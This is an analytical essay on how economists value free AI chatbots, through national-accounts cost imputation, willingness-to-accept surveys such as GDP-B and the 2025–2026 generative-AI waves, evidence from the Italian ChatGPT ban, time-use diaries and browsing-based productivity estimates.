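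The method will also have to deal with advertising in chatbots. OpenAI describes its free tier as "ad- and commerce-supported" in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT may be free to use* reports that free users and subscribers on the $8-a-month plan have begun to see advertisements. Nakamura and colleagues value advertising-supported content by its advertising revenue. If they moved ChatGPT into that category and the advertisements brought in less than the free service costs to provide, ChatGPT's imputed value would drop without any change for users.

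### What the international standard allows

US statisticians first raised the idea of counting free media as household consumption in 1954, and economists debated it at length in the 1970s. The core accounts have never adopted it, and the 2025 System of National Accounts (SNA) still excludes it but encourages countries to publish such estimates separately.

The United Nations' *Digitalisation*, a draft of the standard's chapter on the digital economy, argues that GDP already includes the cost of free services indirectly. A soap maker recovers the cost of its advertising in the price of soap, and a chatbot company recovers the cost of its free version in the price of subscriptions. This requires the company's sales to cover its costs, and OpenAI's did not in 2025. Its cost of revenue and its sales and marketing expenses used up all of its $13.07 billion in revenue, and it spent another $19.18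 billion on research and development. To the extent that investors pay for free use, the cost is not in the price of anything customers buy.

The drafters recommend an extended account, a set of figures published alongside GDP, for countries that want to show what households receive. They consider four possible values for a free service: its production cost, its worth to users, the worth of the privacy that users give up, and the benefit to the company. They prefer production cost because it is the easiest to estimate and the most consistent with the rest of the accounts. Nakamura and colleagues also favor production cost.

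Nakamura and colleagues treat the household as a small business that produces attention and data in return for the free service, and they say their method needs no major conceptual change to the SNA. The UN drafters disagree, holding that letting a company collect your data is not production, so any imputed payment for it is a kind of rent. They also warn that counting the free service as both household consumption and an input to advertising would double count it in GDP. The drafters have the better case, because attention fails the third-party criterion that Coyle and colleagues use for housework, since nobody can look at an advertisement on your behalf.

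Under the standard, if a translation app that used to cost money becomes free, the deflator for household consumption should fall, because the same spending now buys more. But the standard excludes gains from a free product that does not directly replace a priced one if measuring those gains would require assumptions that are hard to justify. A chatbot that replaces a human tutor would probably fall under this exclusion, because the two services differ in so many ways.

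### Cost is not worth

A service's cost can fall while its value to users stays the same. If engineers halve the computing needed for each answer and people ask the same questions as before, the service's imputed value in dollars falls by half. The imputed value rises if a company uses more computing for each answer, whether or not the answers get better.

The gap between cost and worth can be very large. The survey-based estimate of AI's value to US consumers in late 2024, $97 billion a year, is about 25 times what OpenAI spent worldwide that year on cost of revenue, sales and marketing. *Measuring the value of free digital goods*, a British study, instead values free products at the price of their premium versions. If 100 million people used a free chatbot whose paid version cost $20 a month, this method would give $24 billion a year, but it would credit free users with features that only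 subscribers get. Another method is to value the data that companies collect. Bhutani, Ordoñez and Veldkamp (2026), in *The Missing Value of Data*, estimate that data across the economy is worth about 1.5% of GDP, but that covers far more than what people type into chatbots.

For someone forecasting AI progress, cost is useful mainly as a measure of resources. It shows how much computing and labor companies are willing to spend on users who don't pay, which helps estimate demand for data centers and how long investors will keep covering losses. A higher cost doesn't show that the systems can do anything new, because it may reflect more users, longer answers or more expensive electricity. Value to users measures how much people would miss the tools they have now. It depends partly on how good the alternatives are, and it could stay flat while models became much better at AI research, which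 few households need.

The BEA working paper uses the size of training datasets to account for quality improvements in the real growth of free AI services. Forecasters can look up dataset sizes directly, so the real growth figures may add little to what they know about capability.

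## Asking people what they would accept to give up chatbots

Another way to value a free chatbot is to offer its users money to stop using it. A person's willingness to accept (WTA) is the smallest payment for which they would give up something they already have. This method produced the $97 billion estimate of what AI was worth to US consumers in 2024.

Few people can say offhand how much money they would accept to go without a search engine for a month. Researchers therefore use choice experiments, in which they offer people randomly assigned amounts and infer the service's value from their yes-or-no answers.

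### Paying people to leave Facebook

Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, asked American Facebook users whether they would give up Facebook for a month in return for a payment. Each person saw a single offer between $1 and $1,000. The share of people who refuse each amount traces a demand curve, and the amount that half of them would refuse is the median willingness to accept (WTA).

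The researchers told participants that they would carry out the choice of one person in every 200, and would check remotely that anyone who took the money stayed off Facebook. Someone who would give up Facebook for no less than $40 therefore had no reason to turn down $50 or accept $30. Economists call a design like this incentive-compatible.

The median payment people would accept to give up Facebook was $48.49 a month in 2016 and $37.76 in 2017. The 95% confidence intervals overlapped ($32 to $72 and $27 to $52), so the researchers could not tell whether the value had fallen. People who spent more time on Facebook wanted more money, and people who also used Instagram or YouTube wanted less, as expected if those services are substitutes for Facebook.

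Students in a European laboratory experiment wanted a median of €59 to go without digital maps for a month, €97 for Facebook and €536 for WhatsApp, but nothing for Twitter. *Sex, Drugs and Economics* describes a related experiment on phone cameras, in which researchers sealed the lenses with signed tape that broke if anyone tried to peel it off.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers also collected about 65,000 answers through Google Surveys, this time without real payments. In 2017, the median American wanted $17,530 to give up all search engines for a year, $8,414 for email, $322 for social media and $155 for instant messaging. Yet Facebook alone came to $453 a year, at $37.76 a month, which is more than the $322 for all social media. The two groups differed, and only the Facebook users' answers had real consequences, but a gap this large suggests that the method is better at ranking goods than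 at putting a dollar value on any one of them. The rankings were similar when the researchers instead asked people to pick the most and least valuable items from short lists.

### From single goods to GDP-B

GDP-B adds the consumer surplus from new and free goods to GDP. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025), in *GDP-B*, developed the theory and applied it to Facebook and smartphone cameras. It starts from a person's total income,

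$$T_t = p_t q_t + w_t z_t$$

where $p_t q_t$ is ordinary market income, $z_t$ is the quantity of the free good and $w_t$ is the value that researchers impute to it from choice experiments. Before the good exists, $z_t$ is zero. GDP-B growth is the change in $T$ after adjusting for inflation. WTA thus does the job that Hicks gave to the reservation price.

In *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI*, Collis reports that between 2004 and 2017, Facebook added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to US growth by this measure, and better smartphones added 0.63 points. The smartphone figure deserves more caution because the camera experiment behind it used students in a Dutch laboratory.

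"Sex, Drugs and Economics" objects that GDP-B includes only the goods that researchers have chosen to value. If new goods make people value older ones less, adding only the surplus from the new goods exaggerates growth. This matters for chatbots because they replace some uses of search engines and reference sites.

The remedy is to value many more goods, and the GDP-B team has begun to do so. In *GDP-B* (2025), a conference talk, Brynjolfsson described how some 33,000 Americans had valued hundreds of items, from eggs to air conditioning. The surplus from 24 categories of digital goods came to $900 a month per person, about 18% of average income. That sum accounts for substitution within a category, such as between Google Maps and Apple Maps, but not between categories. If chatbots and search engines are in different categories, a task that either can do well adds little to the sum, because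 people who gave up one would still have the other.

### What chatbot users say they would accept

The main estimates for AI come from *What is Generative AI Worth?* by Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), who surveyed about 1,500 American users of generative AI in July 2025 and 2,000 in March 2026. Each respondent saw one sum, chosen at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500, and said whether they would accept it to give up all AI tools like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot for a month, starting the next morning. Nobody received the money or had to give up the tools.

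| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean WTA per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median WTA per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Users | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Total per year | $116.2 billion | $172.3 billion |

The annual total is the monthly mean times the number of users times twelve. For March 2026, that is $124.50 × 115.3 million × 12. The number of users comes from applying adoption rates from surveys by Bick and colleagues to Americans aged 18 to 64. The total therefore excludes users over 64, although the WTA surveys included them.

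A third wave in July 2026 brought the total to $183 billion, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*. Value per user had fallen slightly since March, so the increase came from user growth. The lab explains that subscription fees don't need to be subtracted from these totals, because subscribers already consider the $20 they would save by giving up a $20 plan when deciding whether to accept an offer.

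The mean is much higher than the median. Half of users in March 2026 would have given up every AI tool for a month for about $11 or less, while a minority would have refused hundreds of dollars. If every user placed the median value on AI, the annual total would be only $16 billion. The mean is the right figure for a total because it includes the few people who would lose a lot, but it makes the total depend on their answers.

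How often people use AI predicts their valuation better than any other characteristic. The median valuation was about $37 a month higher for regular users than for infrequent ones, after accounting for other characteristics. It was $9 higher for people who use AI at work and $3 higher for people with a paid subscription.

### How the $500 cap sets the total

Brynjolfsson and colleagues fit a logit curve to the answers, using the logarithm of the price. In this model, the share of users who keep AI when offered $p$ dollars is

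$$S(p) = \frac{1}{1 + (p/m)^{\beta}}$$

where $m$ is the median and $\beta$ is the slope, which controls how quickly refusals become rarer as offers rise. The mean WTA is the area under this curve, and the researchers stop measuring the area at their highest offer, $500.

The published results do not include the slope, but only a slope of about 0.41 fits both the published median of $11.48 and the published mean of $124.50. That slope implies that a one-unit rise in the log price makes people 8.5 percentage points more likely to accept, which is close to the 8.7 points in the regression table.

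A curve with a slope below 1 has no finite mean. At high prices, $S(p)$ is close to $(m/p)^{\beta}$, so each time the price doubles, the share of users still refusing falls by only about a quarter. The range of prices also doubles, so each doubling adds more area under the curve than the one before, and the cap therefore determines the estimated mean. The figures in the next table are calculated from the published median and mean, with 115.3 million users throughout.

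| Cap on monthly value | Users still refusing at the cap | Mean WTA per month | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 29% | $39 | $53 billion |
| $200 | 24% | $65 | $89 billion |
| $500 (as published) | 18% | $125 | $172 billion |
| $1,000 | 14% | $202 | $279 billion |
| $2,000 | 11% | $322 | $446 billion |

More than two-thirds of the published total comes from value above $100 a month, but the curve is probably inaccurate at high prices. Extended past the $500 cap, it implies that almost 6% of users would turn down $10,000 to give up AI for one month. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their cap conservative because some people would surely refuse more than $500, which would be right if the curve were accurate at high prices.

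The fitted curve also seems too high at $500. It has about 17.5% of users refusing that offer, but the researchers report that 12% did. About 270 people saw each offer, so the margin of error on the 12% is about four points either way, and chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. A curve through both the median and the 12% would have a slope of about 0.53. Its mean, still capped at $500, would be about $100 a month, and the total would be $138 billion instead of $172 billion.

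The earlier estimate depended just as much on its highest offers. In *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025), Collis and Brynjolfsson multiplied a mean of $98 a month by 82 million users. Collis's slides show that 56% of users would keep their AI tools rather than accept $1 to give them up for a month. That share fell to 42% at $20, 27.5% at $150 and 12.2% at $400, the highest offer. Joining all seven published points with straight lines and measuring the area under them up to $400 reproduces the $98. About half of it comes from the range between $150 and $400, where nobody received an offer.

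### How fast the value has grown

The total grew by 48% between July 2025 and March 2026, according to the published figures. But the July 2025 figure is probably low, because it uses the 48% adoption rate that Bick and colleagues measured in February 2025. Their rate was 52% in May and 55% in August. The March 2026 figure uses the November 2025 rate of 56% and is probably also a little low.

Adoption rates closer to the survey dates give slower growth. Interpolating between May and August puts the July 2025 rate at about 54%. If value per user was no higher in July 2026 than in March 2026, the July total of $183 billion requires at least 122 million users, or about 59% of Americans aged 18 to 64, so 58% is a reasonable guess for March.

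| Wave | Published total | Recalculated total |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $116 billion | $131 billion |
| March 2026 | $172 billion | $179 billion |
| July 2026 | $183 billion | – |

Growth from July 2025 to March 2026 falls to 37%, and growth over the full year to July 2026 falls from 58% to 40%, which is still fast. The year's increase is roughly 0.2% of 2024 US GDP, which was about $29 trillion, and it adds more to GDP-B growth than Facebook did in a typical year.

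The paper has some smaller inconsistencies. It gives the 2025 median as $3.39 in its table of results but as $2.27 in the text, so the median grew by a factor of either five or 3.4. It also reports that the number of users grew by 21%, but its user counts imply 17%.

The date of the first measurement is a more serious puzzle. The mean for July 2025 is $98, based on 1,491 people and offers of up to $500. Collis's slides also give a mean of $98, but from 2,000 people at the end of 2024 and offers of up to $400. The answers on the slides imply a median of between $3 and $4, close to the $3.39 in the paper. If these were separate surveys, mean value per user did not change for half a year and then rose by 27% in eight months. If they were the same survey, one of the dates is wrong, and the 27% rise may have taken more than a year. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also mention a survey of 502 people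 in December 2024, in which the median was $0.52.

A rough calculation from the sample size puts the sampling error on the March 2026 mean at about $12 either way. The rise from $98 is large enough to be real. The slight dip by July 2026 is probably noise, and it isn't evidence that AI systems got worse.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues find the rise in value unsurprising, given how much the models improved. Better models are a likely cause, but people may also have built more of their routines around chatbots or started using them at work. The surveys cannot separate these explanations.

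### Would people give the same answers with money at stake?

No one had to give up a chatbot, so respondents could answer without much thought. According to Collis, real offers to give up Facebook produced values 3.5 times those from hypothetical offers, perhaps because quitting sounds easier than it is. Economists usually worry about the opposite bias, that people exaggerate when their answers have no consequences. If the factor of 3.5 held for chatbots, the total for March 2026 would be about $600 billion, but one social network is weak evidence about a different kind of product. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that any bias probably affects each wave in the same way, which makes the changes more trustworthy than the levels. That is reasonable if people's familiarity with AI stays about the same, but it may have changed between 2025 and 2026.

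Another objection is that people typically demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Their income limits what they can pay but not what they can ask for. People also dislike losing what they have, and some refuse on principle to pay for things that have always been free. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that WTA is the right measure for people who already have access, and it does measure how much worse off they would be without AI. But it is equally valid to ask how much they would have paid to get access in the first place, and that amount is typically smaller.

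Actual purchases suggest a smaller value than the survey does. The fitted curve implies that 44% of users would refuse $20 to go without AI for a month, yet Egan and colleagues found that only 2.9% of consumers were paying for a major AI service. These figures measure different things, because people who accept the survey's offer would also lose the free versions. Egan and colleagues also find that a service is worth less to someone who already has access to another. Low sales are therefore compatible with a high value for AI as a whole, but they aren't evidence for it.

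In March 2026, 25.5% of respondents said they had a paid subscription. The same card data suggest a much lower share, because if 2.9% of all consumers pay and 56% use AI, only about 5% of users pay. Part of the gap arises because the survey counted subscriptions that an employer pays for, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that unusually keen users are overrepresented. The respondents came from Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money, and the researchers matched them to the population by age, sex and ethnicity. The researchers took the number of users from elsewhere, so an excess of AI users on Prolific doesn't inflate the user count, but an excess of heavy users would still inflate the mean.

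Brynjolfsson acknowledges that online panels attract professional respondents and that some now use AI to fill in surveys. One of the team's responses is to supplement human answers with simulated ones from language models. In a test, GPT-4 Turbo's median valuations of Facebook did not differ significantly from those of people surveyed between 2016 and 2024. But some of the 2016 and 2017 results were published in 2019, so they may have been in the model's training data.

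Results also vary between surveys by the same researchers. In his talk, Brynjolfsson reported a "very preliminary" median of $25 a month for ChatGPT alone, from surveys in December 2024 and March 2025, which is far above the $0.52 for all AI tools together in December 2024 and above either figure for July 2025. One product can't be worth more to the same person than a bundle that includes it. The surveys used different samples and formats, which evidently make a large difference when valuations are this low.

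### A month without AI, and compared with what?

Going without a chatbot for a month is easier than losing it for good, because a user can put off some tasks until the month is over or ask a colleague. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore think that people might require more than twelve times the monthly payment to give up chatbots for a year, which would make their total too low. People might also require less, because a year gives them time to find substitutes and relearn old habits.

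The answer also depends on the alternatives available at the time of the survey. The family in the earlier example valued its chatbot at up to $180 a month and could go back to a tutor whose lessons were worth $60 a month more to it than they cost. It would therefore need at least $120 a month to give up the chatbot, which is what it gained by switching. Now suppose that so many families switch that the tutor closes down. The family would then need $180, because it could no longer go back to the tutor. Its WTA rises by $60, although the chatbot teaches no better than before and the family is no better off.

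Displacement tends to reduce spending and web traffic, but it can inflate measures of consumer surplus. If chatbots drive reference sites and homework forums out of business, users will value chatbots more highly in later surveys, partly because the old sites are gone. Year-to-year growth in willingness to accept (WTA) would then overstate the growth in welfare. Researchers could test for this by also asking what people would accept to give up search engines, tutors or reference sites, and checking whether those values fall as the value of chatbots rises.

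The answers can also be wrong in the opposite direction, because respondents imagining a month without AI may not think of the search results and other software that increasingly include it.

### When users would rather nobody had the product

A person may want a lot of money to give up a product while everyone else keeps it, and still prefer a world without it. Leonardo Bursztyn and several co-authors argued this about social media, based on experiments with college students. The platforms were worth a great deal to the students by the usual measure, but the effect on welfare turned negative once the researchers accounted for how much students lose by being left out when others stay.

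In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (2025), Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues asked parents of teenagers how much they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription, worth $60, for their child's education. The offers were real, and each parent named an amount for each of four situations, in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI.

The average rose by $1.83 for every 10-point increase in use by other teenagers. It therefore rose by about $11, or more than 60%, as use went from 20% to 80%. Even at 80%, the average was below $30, which is half the retail price. Parents seem to have mainly feared that their own child would fall behind. In follow-up experiments, there was little sign that they took other teenagers' use as evidence that the product was good.

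Some parents also read that high school students who had used ChatGPT without restrictions later scored nearly 20% lower on a mathematics test taken without it. Reading this changed their beliefs about AI but had almost no effect on what they would pay. It did make them more likely to prefer a world in which no student was allowed to use AI, with 57% preferring this, compared with 44% of the other parents.

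For these parents, part of the value of a subscription is protection against a disadvantage that other people's subscriptions create. Adding up such values overstates what families gain together, increasingly so as adoption rises. How much of the $172 billion reflects this kind of protection depends on how much people use AI for competitive activities, such as getting grades, applying for jobs and some office work, rather than for tasks like translating a letter or fixing a recipe. The most common use in the March 2026 survey, reported by 83% of respondents, was looking for information, which is mostly not competitive. But nearly half used AI for work, and those users valued it more.

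Habit is a related problem, because people who wish they used something less may still demand a high price to stop. Hunt Allcott and co-authors found that a lack of self-control accounts for 31% of social media use, and Brynjolfsson includes this finding in a list of costs that GDP-B might one day subtract. It is unclear whether the same problem applies to chatbots, though Brynjolfsson and colleagues list digital addiction and loss of expertise among the effects that their estimate leaves out.

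### Why surplus exceeds revenue

Collis and Brynjolfsson compare their estimate of $97 billion for 2024 with about $7 billion in US revenue from generative AI, which would leave consumers with about 93% of the benefits. William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators captured only 2% to 3% of the total gains from new technology in the United States in the second half of the twentieth century, so a large consumer share doesn't imply that the estimate is wrong or that AI companies charge far too little. Competitors copy a successful product, prices fall toward the cost of making it, and buyers keep more of the gains. Egan and colleagues expect consumers to keep a large share of the surplus from AI because AI companies sell close substitutes.

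Nordhaus, however, measured profits rather than revenue. OpenAI's costs exceeded its revenue in 2025, so a comparison like his would show a loss for the company. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put worldwide consumer revenue for 2025 at $14.2 billion, based on a forecast by the research firm Gartner from the middle of that year. The forecast may have been low, since OpenAI alone took in $13.07 billion in 2025, though some of that came from businesses. Even twice the forecast would be far below the estimated surplus.

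A high ratio of surplus to revenue is thus normal, but it doesn't confirm the surplus estimate, because the ratio would be high whether the total surplus were $53 billion or $446 billion.

### Evidence from losing access

Observing how people behave when they lose access to a chatbot would be a better test than asking them. ChatGPT became unavailable in Italy for about four weeks in the spring of 2023, after an order from the country's data protection authority. Three studies used the ban to compare changes in programmers' work on GitHub, a website for sharing code, between Italy and other countries.

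*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that Italian users with an organizational affiliation were less likely to release software in the first two working days of the ban, after which their output recovered. Searches for VPNs, tools that can make a user seem to be in another country, surged. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output, but less experienced programmers became more productive without ChatGPT. *Beyond Code* (2025), however, found that beginners' productivity fell by 15.2% and had not fully recovered four weeks after the ban ended. Experienced programmers showed no significant change.

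The studies disagree even on the direction of the effect on beginners. The ban was also easy to get around, so a quick recovery could mean either that programmers did not need ChatGPT or that they needed it enough to regain access. The version of ChatGPT that Italians lost in 2023 was also much weaker than the tools that people valued in 2026. We can learn very little about consumer surplus from the ban, since a programmer who produces as much without ChatGPT may still find the work more tedious.

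A trial that pays people to give up chatbots, like the one for Facebook, would come closer to measuring real behavior. The largest trial that paid people to abstain, run with Facebook's owner, Meta, covered 40,000 people in 13 countries. About 400 of them took the money and deactivated their accounts. Two years later, 92.7% of that group were active again, almost the same share as among everyone else. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that future work on AI validate its results against real behavior.

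Researchers would find it harder to check whether participants had given up chatbots than Facebook. Meta can see whether someone has logged in to Facebook, but no company can see whether a participant has switched from ChatGPT to Gemini, borrowed a friend's account or read an AI summary above a list of search results. Researchers could start with one chatbot, if its provider cooperated, but they would then measure only what that chatbot is worth to people who can still use its rivals. That may be close to zero for most people even if AI as a whole is worth a great deal to them. To value AI as a whole, researchers could ask participants to install software that blocks every major chatbot, and pay only those who leave it running.

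## Time saved and spent at home

A free chatbot takes up its users' time, and economists can observe how people spend their time without asking them what a service is worth. Hausman's formula puts the surplus from any free good at zero because nobody spends money on it. The formula works for free goods if the price includes the value of the user's time.

### Time as a price

Austan Goolsbee and Peter Klenow used this idea in 2006 to value the internet. Home internet access took up a tiny share of consumer spending, but people spent around 10% of their leisure time online. An hour online is an hour not spent on paid work or another pastime, so Goolsbee and Klenow priced it at the user's wage. Because wages differ, so does the price of an hour, and this is what an economist needs to estimate a demand curve. If people with higher wages spend less of their free time online, the size of the difference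 gives the elasticity. With $w$ for the hourly wage, $h$ for hours online and $\varepsilon$ for the elasticity, the straight-line approximation becomes

$$\text{surplus} \approx \frac{0.5 \times w \times h}{\varepsilon}$$

For someone who earns $20 an hour, spends seven hours a week online and has an elasticity of 2, the surplus is $35 a week.

*The Attention Economy* (Brynjolfsson and Oh, 2012) reports that Goolsbee and Klenow put the consumer surplus from the internet at around 3% of income if the demand curve is straight. The surplus could be as high as 25% if the curve makes the first minutes online almost infinitely valuable. Feenstra's figures exceed Hausman's because of the same difference in demand curves.

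Brynjolfsson and Oh treated television as a closer substitute for the internet than other goods. They also gave the first minutes online a finite value and allowed for improvements in the internet's quality since 2002. They estimated that free internet services added about $106 billion a year to consumer surplus between 2007 and 2011, or 0.74% of GDP. When they used spending alone, without time, the figure for the internet was $4.2 billion. In a later version of the paper, Brynjolfsson, Kim and Oh (2024) measured the surplus as the fall in GDP that would hurt people as much as losing the free internet.

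The wage is a rough measure of the value of free time, because most employees cannot choose to work an extra half hour for pay and retired people have no wage. If a free hour is worth half the wage, the surplus in the formula is half as large.

### When a better tool takes less time

Time spent is a sensible sign of value when people enjoy the time itself, as they do with television. But people mostly use chatbots, like search engines, to get something done, and would be happy to finish sooner. Brynjolfsson and Oh cite Hal Varian's 2006 estimate, based on time saved, that Google's search engine was worth up to $120 billion a year.

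Suppose a household looks up ten questions a week, and each takes 12 minutes with a search engine, or two hours in all. A chatbot cuts this to three minutes per question. The household may now ask more questions, depending on its elasticity of demand for answers:

| Elasticity | Questions a week | Minutes spent | Gain to the household, in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 30 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 60 | 120 |
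| 1 | 40 | 120 | 166 |
| 1.5 | 80 | 240 | 240 |

The last column shows the consumer surplus gained when the time needed to get an answer falls from 12 minutes to three. The household gains in every row, but the total time it spends may fall by three-quarters, stay the same or double. Measuring value by time spent would show a loss in the first two rows.

Time savings, the extra hours that the same work would have taken without AI, are also a poor measure of the gain. With an elasticity of 0.5, the household's 20 questions would have taken 240 minutes without the chatbot, so its time savings are 180 minutes. But at 12 minutes per question, it would have asked only half of them, so its gain is worth only 120 minutes. The chatbot frees 60 minutes for other things.

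### What a time diary records

The American Time Use Survey (ATUS) is the main official source on how Americans spend their time. In 2025, interviewers spoke to about 6,100 people aged 15 or over (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *American Time Use Survey*, 2026). Each person described a single day, from 4 a.m. to 4 a.m., over the telephone, and coders gave every activity a six-digit code.

The codes describe what people were doing and mostly ignore the tools they used. If someone orders groceries online, the coder enters grocery shopping. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* therefore warns that the survey is "not a good source" on time spent online. By the same logic, parents who ask a chatbot how to explain fractions would be coded as helping with homework, and a cook who asks it for a buttermilk substitute would be coded as preparing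 food.

Chatbot use also often goes unrecorded when it accompanies another activity. If people report two activities at once and cannot separate them, the interviewer records the main one. If both still end up in the diary, coders use the first, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey (ATUS) Coding Rules* (2025). There are exceptions for travel and childcare, but someone who uses a chatbot while watching a film on television will usually be recorded only as watching television.

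A long, aimless conversation with a chatbot might count as computer use for leisure. That category averaged 13 minutes a day in 2025, according to PPC Land, and games averaged another 24. The combined total rose from 25 minutes in 2015 to 37 in 2025. It had already reached 34 in 2022, as iHeart's *New Survey Reveals How We Spend Our Time* (2023) reported, and ChatGPT was released only at the end of that year. The rise since then is small, and the total includes board games and social media. A reply in *Activity 120308*, a discussion on a forum for users of the data, leaves it to researchers to decide whether the code for computer use covers phones.

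The 2025 results also lack diaries for September 30 to November 11 because of the federal government shutdown. Statisticians gave extra weight to diaries from later in the quarter to make up for the missing ones.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* could measure AI use with a module, about five minutes of extra questions at the end of the interview. The newest module announced on the survey's home page covers leave and flexible work in 2024–25, not AI. In a useful AI module, interviewers would go back through the diary and ask which activities involved a chatbot. They could also ask what people would have done without one, which would help show which activities chatbots replace.

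### Browsing before and after ChatGPT

Automatic browsing records avoid some of these problems. In *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, Michael Blank, Gregor Schubert and Miao Ben Zhang used such records from more than 200,000 American households between 2021 and 2024. The households let the research company Comscore install tracking software on their home computers in return for benefits such as free software. The main results come from 42,886 households with enough data from before and after ChatGPT's release.

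A language model sorted about 160,000 websites by purpose. "Productive" sites include those for education, shopping and looking for work, while "leisure" sites include social networks and games. Google's search engine counts as productive, whatever people search for, and YouTube counts as mixed. By the end of 2024, 16.3% of households had used ChatGPT on their home computer. The share was 24% among the youngest households and 11% among the oldest.

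Comparing households that adopted ChatGPT with those that didn't would be misleading. Someone who loses a job might start using ChatGPT for cover letters and also spend more time on job sites, but ChatGPT would not be the cause of that extra time. Blank and colleagues therefore used an instrument, which is something that makes adoption more likely but should not affect later browsing in any other way. Their instrument was the share of a household's 2021 browsing that went to sites whose main uses ChatGPT could largely take over, such as Wikipedia, the study site Quizlet and the job site Indeed. They compared households of similar age and income in the same metropolitan area, and adjusted for the broad types of site each household visited.

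The estimated effects of adopting ChatGPT are in log points, or hundredths of a natural logarithm. A rise of 151 log points means browsing time is multiplied by $e^{1.51} \approx 4.5$. The intervals below are calculated from the published test statistics.

| Browsing time | Change in log points | Multiple | Approximate 95% interval for the multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sites | 124 | 3.5 | 1.3–9.5 |
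| Leisure | 151 | 4.5 | 1.1–19 |
| Productive | 1 | 1.0 | 0.4–2.8 |
| Mixed | −29 | 0.8 | 0.2–2.6 |

Blank and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT increases leisure browsing and leaves productive browsing unchanged, but their interval for productive browsing ranges from a fall of more than half to a near tripling. There is stronger evidence that households changed how they divide their browsing time. The share spent on leisure sites rose by about 31 percentage points, and the share spent on productive sites fell by about 21.

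The sites people visited around the time they used ChatGPT suggest what they used it for. In half-hour periods that included a visit to ChatGPT, about 80% of browsing time went to productive sites, 25 percentage points more than among similar households that never used it. Adopters also spent a larger share of their time on games and a smaller share on search engines, which fits the idea that ChatGPT replaced some searches.

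### Is a factor of 4.5 plausible?

Taken literally, the estimate means that someone who spent half an hour a day on leisure sites would spend two and a quarter hours a day on them after adopting ChatGPT, which few users would say matches their experience.

The estimates for different kinds of site are also hard to reconcile. The paper's figures for the most visited sites imply that in 2021 productive sites took about 55% of browsing time and mixed sites 27%, which leaves at most 19% for leisure. If leisure browsing grew 4.5 times from that base and the other kinds changed as estimated, total browsing would rise by about 60% at most, but the direct estimate is a rise of nearly 250%. The simplest explanation is that the estimates are very noisy, and a 60% increase does lie within the interval for total browsing. The households whose behavior the instrument captures may also have started with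 a different mix, and averages of logarithms need not add up exactly.

A closer look at the instrument shows why the results are so fragile. When a household's exposure in 2021 is one log unit higher (about 2.7 times as high), it is 1.9 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT, and its leisure browsing grows by 2.9% more. The effect of adoption is the ratio of the two:

$$\frac{0.029}{0.019} \approx 1.5$$

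Dividing by such a small number magnifies any error. If one percentage point of the 2.9% had some other cause, the estimated multiple would drop from 4.5 to 2.7.

Other causes are possible. Many students took classes from home in 2021, and a household with a teenager using study sites that year might have had a school leaver using game sites by 2024. The researchers adjust for the age of the head of the household, but this doesn't fully capture the children's ages. In the study's favor, browsing trends did not differ significantly with exposure in the year before ChatGPT's release, and most of the change came in 2024, when many more households had tried ChatGPT than in the first months. However, one year is a short period for checking earlier trends when the comparison runs to the end of 2024.

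The estimate is probably too high because the panel doesn't cover phones. Pew Research Center found in February 2024 that 23% of American adults had used ChatGPT. Only about a tenth of the households in the panel had used it on their home computers. Pew's figure includes use at work, but many people clearly used ChatGPT on devices the panel doesn't cover. If higher exposure also led people to use ChatGPT on their phones, or to use other chatbots, it increased AI adoption by more than 1.9 points, and the effect per adopter is smaller. If the home-computer data captured only half of the additional adopters, the multiple would be about 2.1.

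Even with a perfect instrument, the estimate would apply only to households that adopted ChatGPT because their earlier browsing overlapped with what it can do, not to the typical user. Blank and colleagues point out that these households probably had more to gain than most.

### From browsing time to productivity

Browsing records show how long people spent on a task but not how much they got done. To estimate productivity, Blank and colleagues adapted a model that Mark Aguiar and co-authors had used to study young men's leisure. They first measured how households divide extra time online, using rainy weather because it gives people a reason to stay in and browse. For every 1% increase in total browsing, leisure browsing rose by 1.37% and productive browsing by 0.93%, so productive browsing should rise about 0.68 times as much as leisure browsing. Leisure browsing rose by 151 log points,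 so the model predicts that productive browsing would rise by 102 log points, but it rose by only 1.

The researchers attribute the gap of 101 log points to efficiency, reasoning that people got through more chores in the same time. The gap is equivalent to a factor of about 2.76, which gives their upper figure of 176%. The lower figure of 76% assumes that ChatGPT also makes leisure browsing more efficient, by half as much.

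In Schubert's *The largest productivity impact of AI may be happening at home*, a post about the study, the range of 76% to 176% appears as an increase in the efficiency of productive tasks. The paper's own table calls it a "scaled" gain. The model's equation, in its simpler form, is

$$(1 - \eta)\,\ln(1 + \delta) = 1.01$$

where $\delta$ is the actual efficiency gain and $\eta$ plays the same part as the elasticity in the example of the household's questions. The 176% is $e^{1.01} - 1$, which is the gain only if $\eta$ is zero, so that people do no more of a task when it gets quicker. The researchers' preferred assumptions put $\eta$ at about 0.84. The left side is then only 0.16 times the logarithm of the true efficiency factor, and solving for that factor gives 519. With the assumptions behind the 76% figure, it is about 32.

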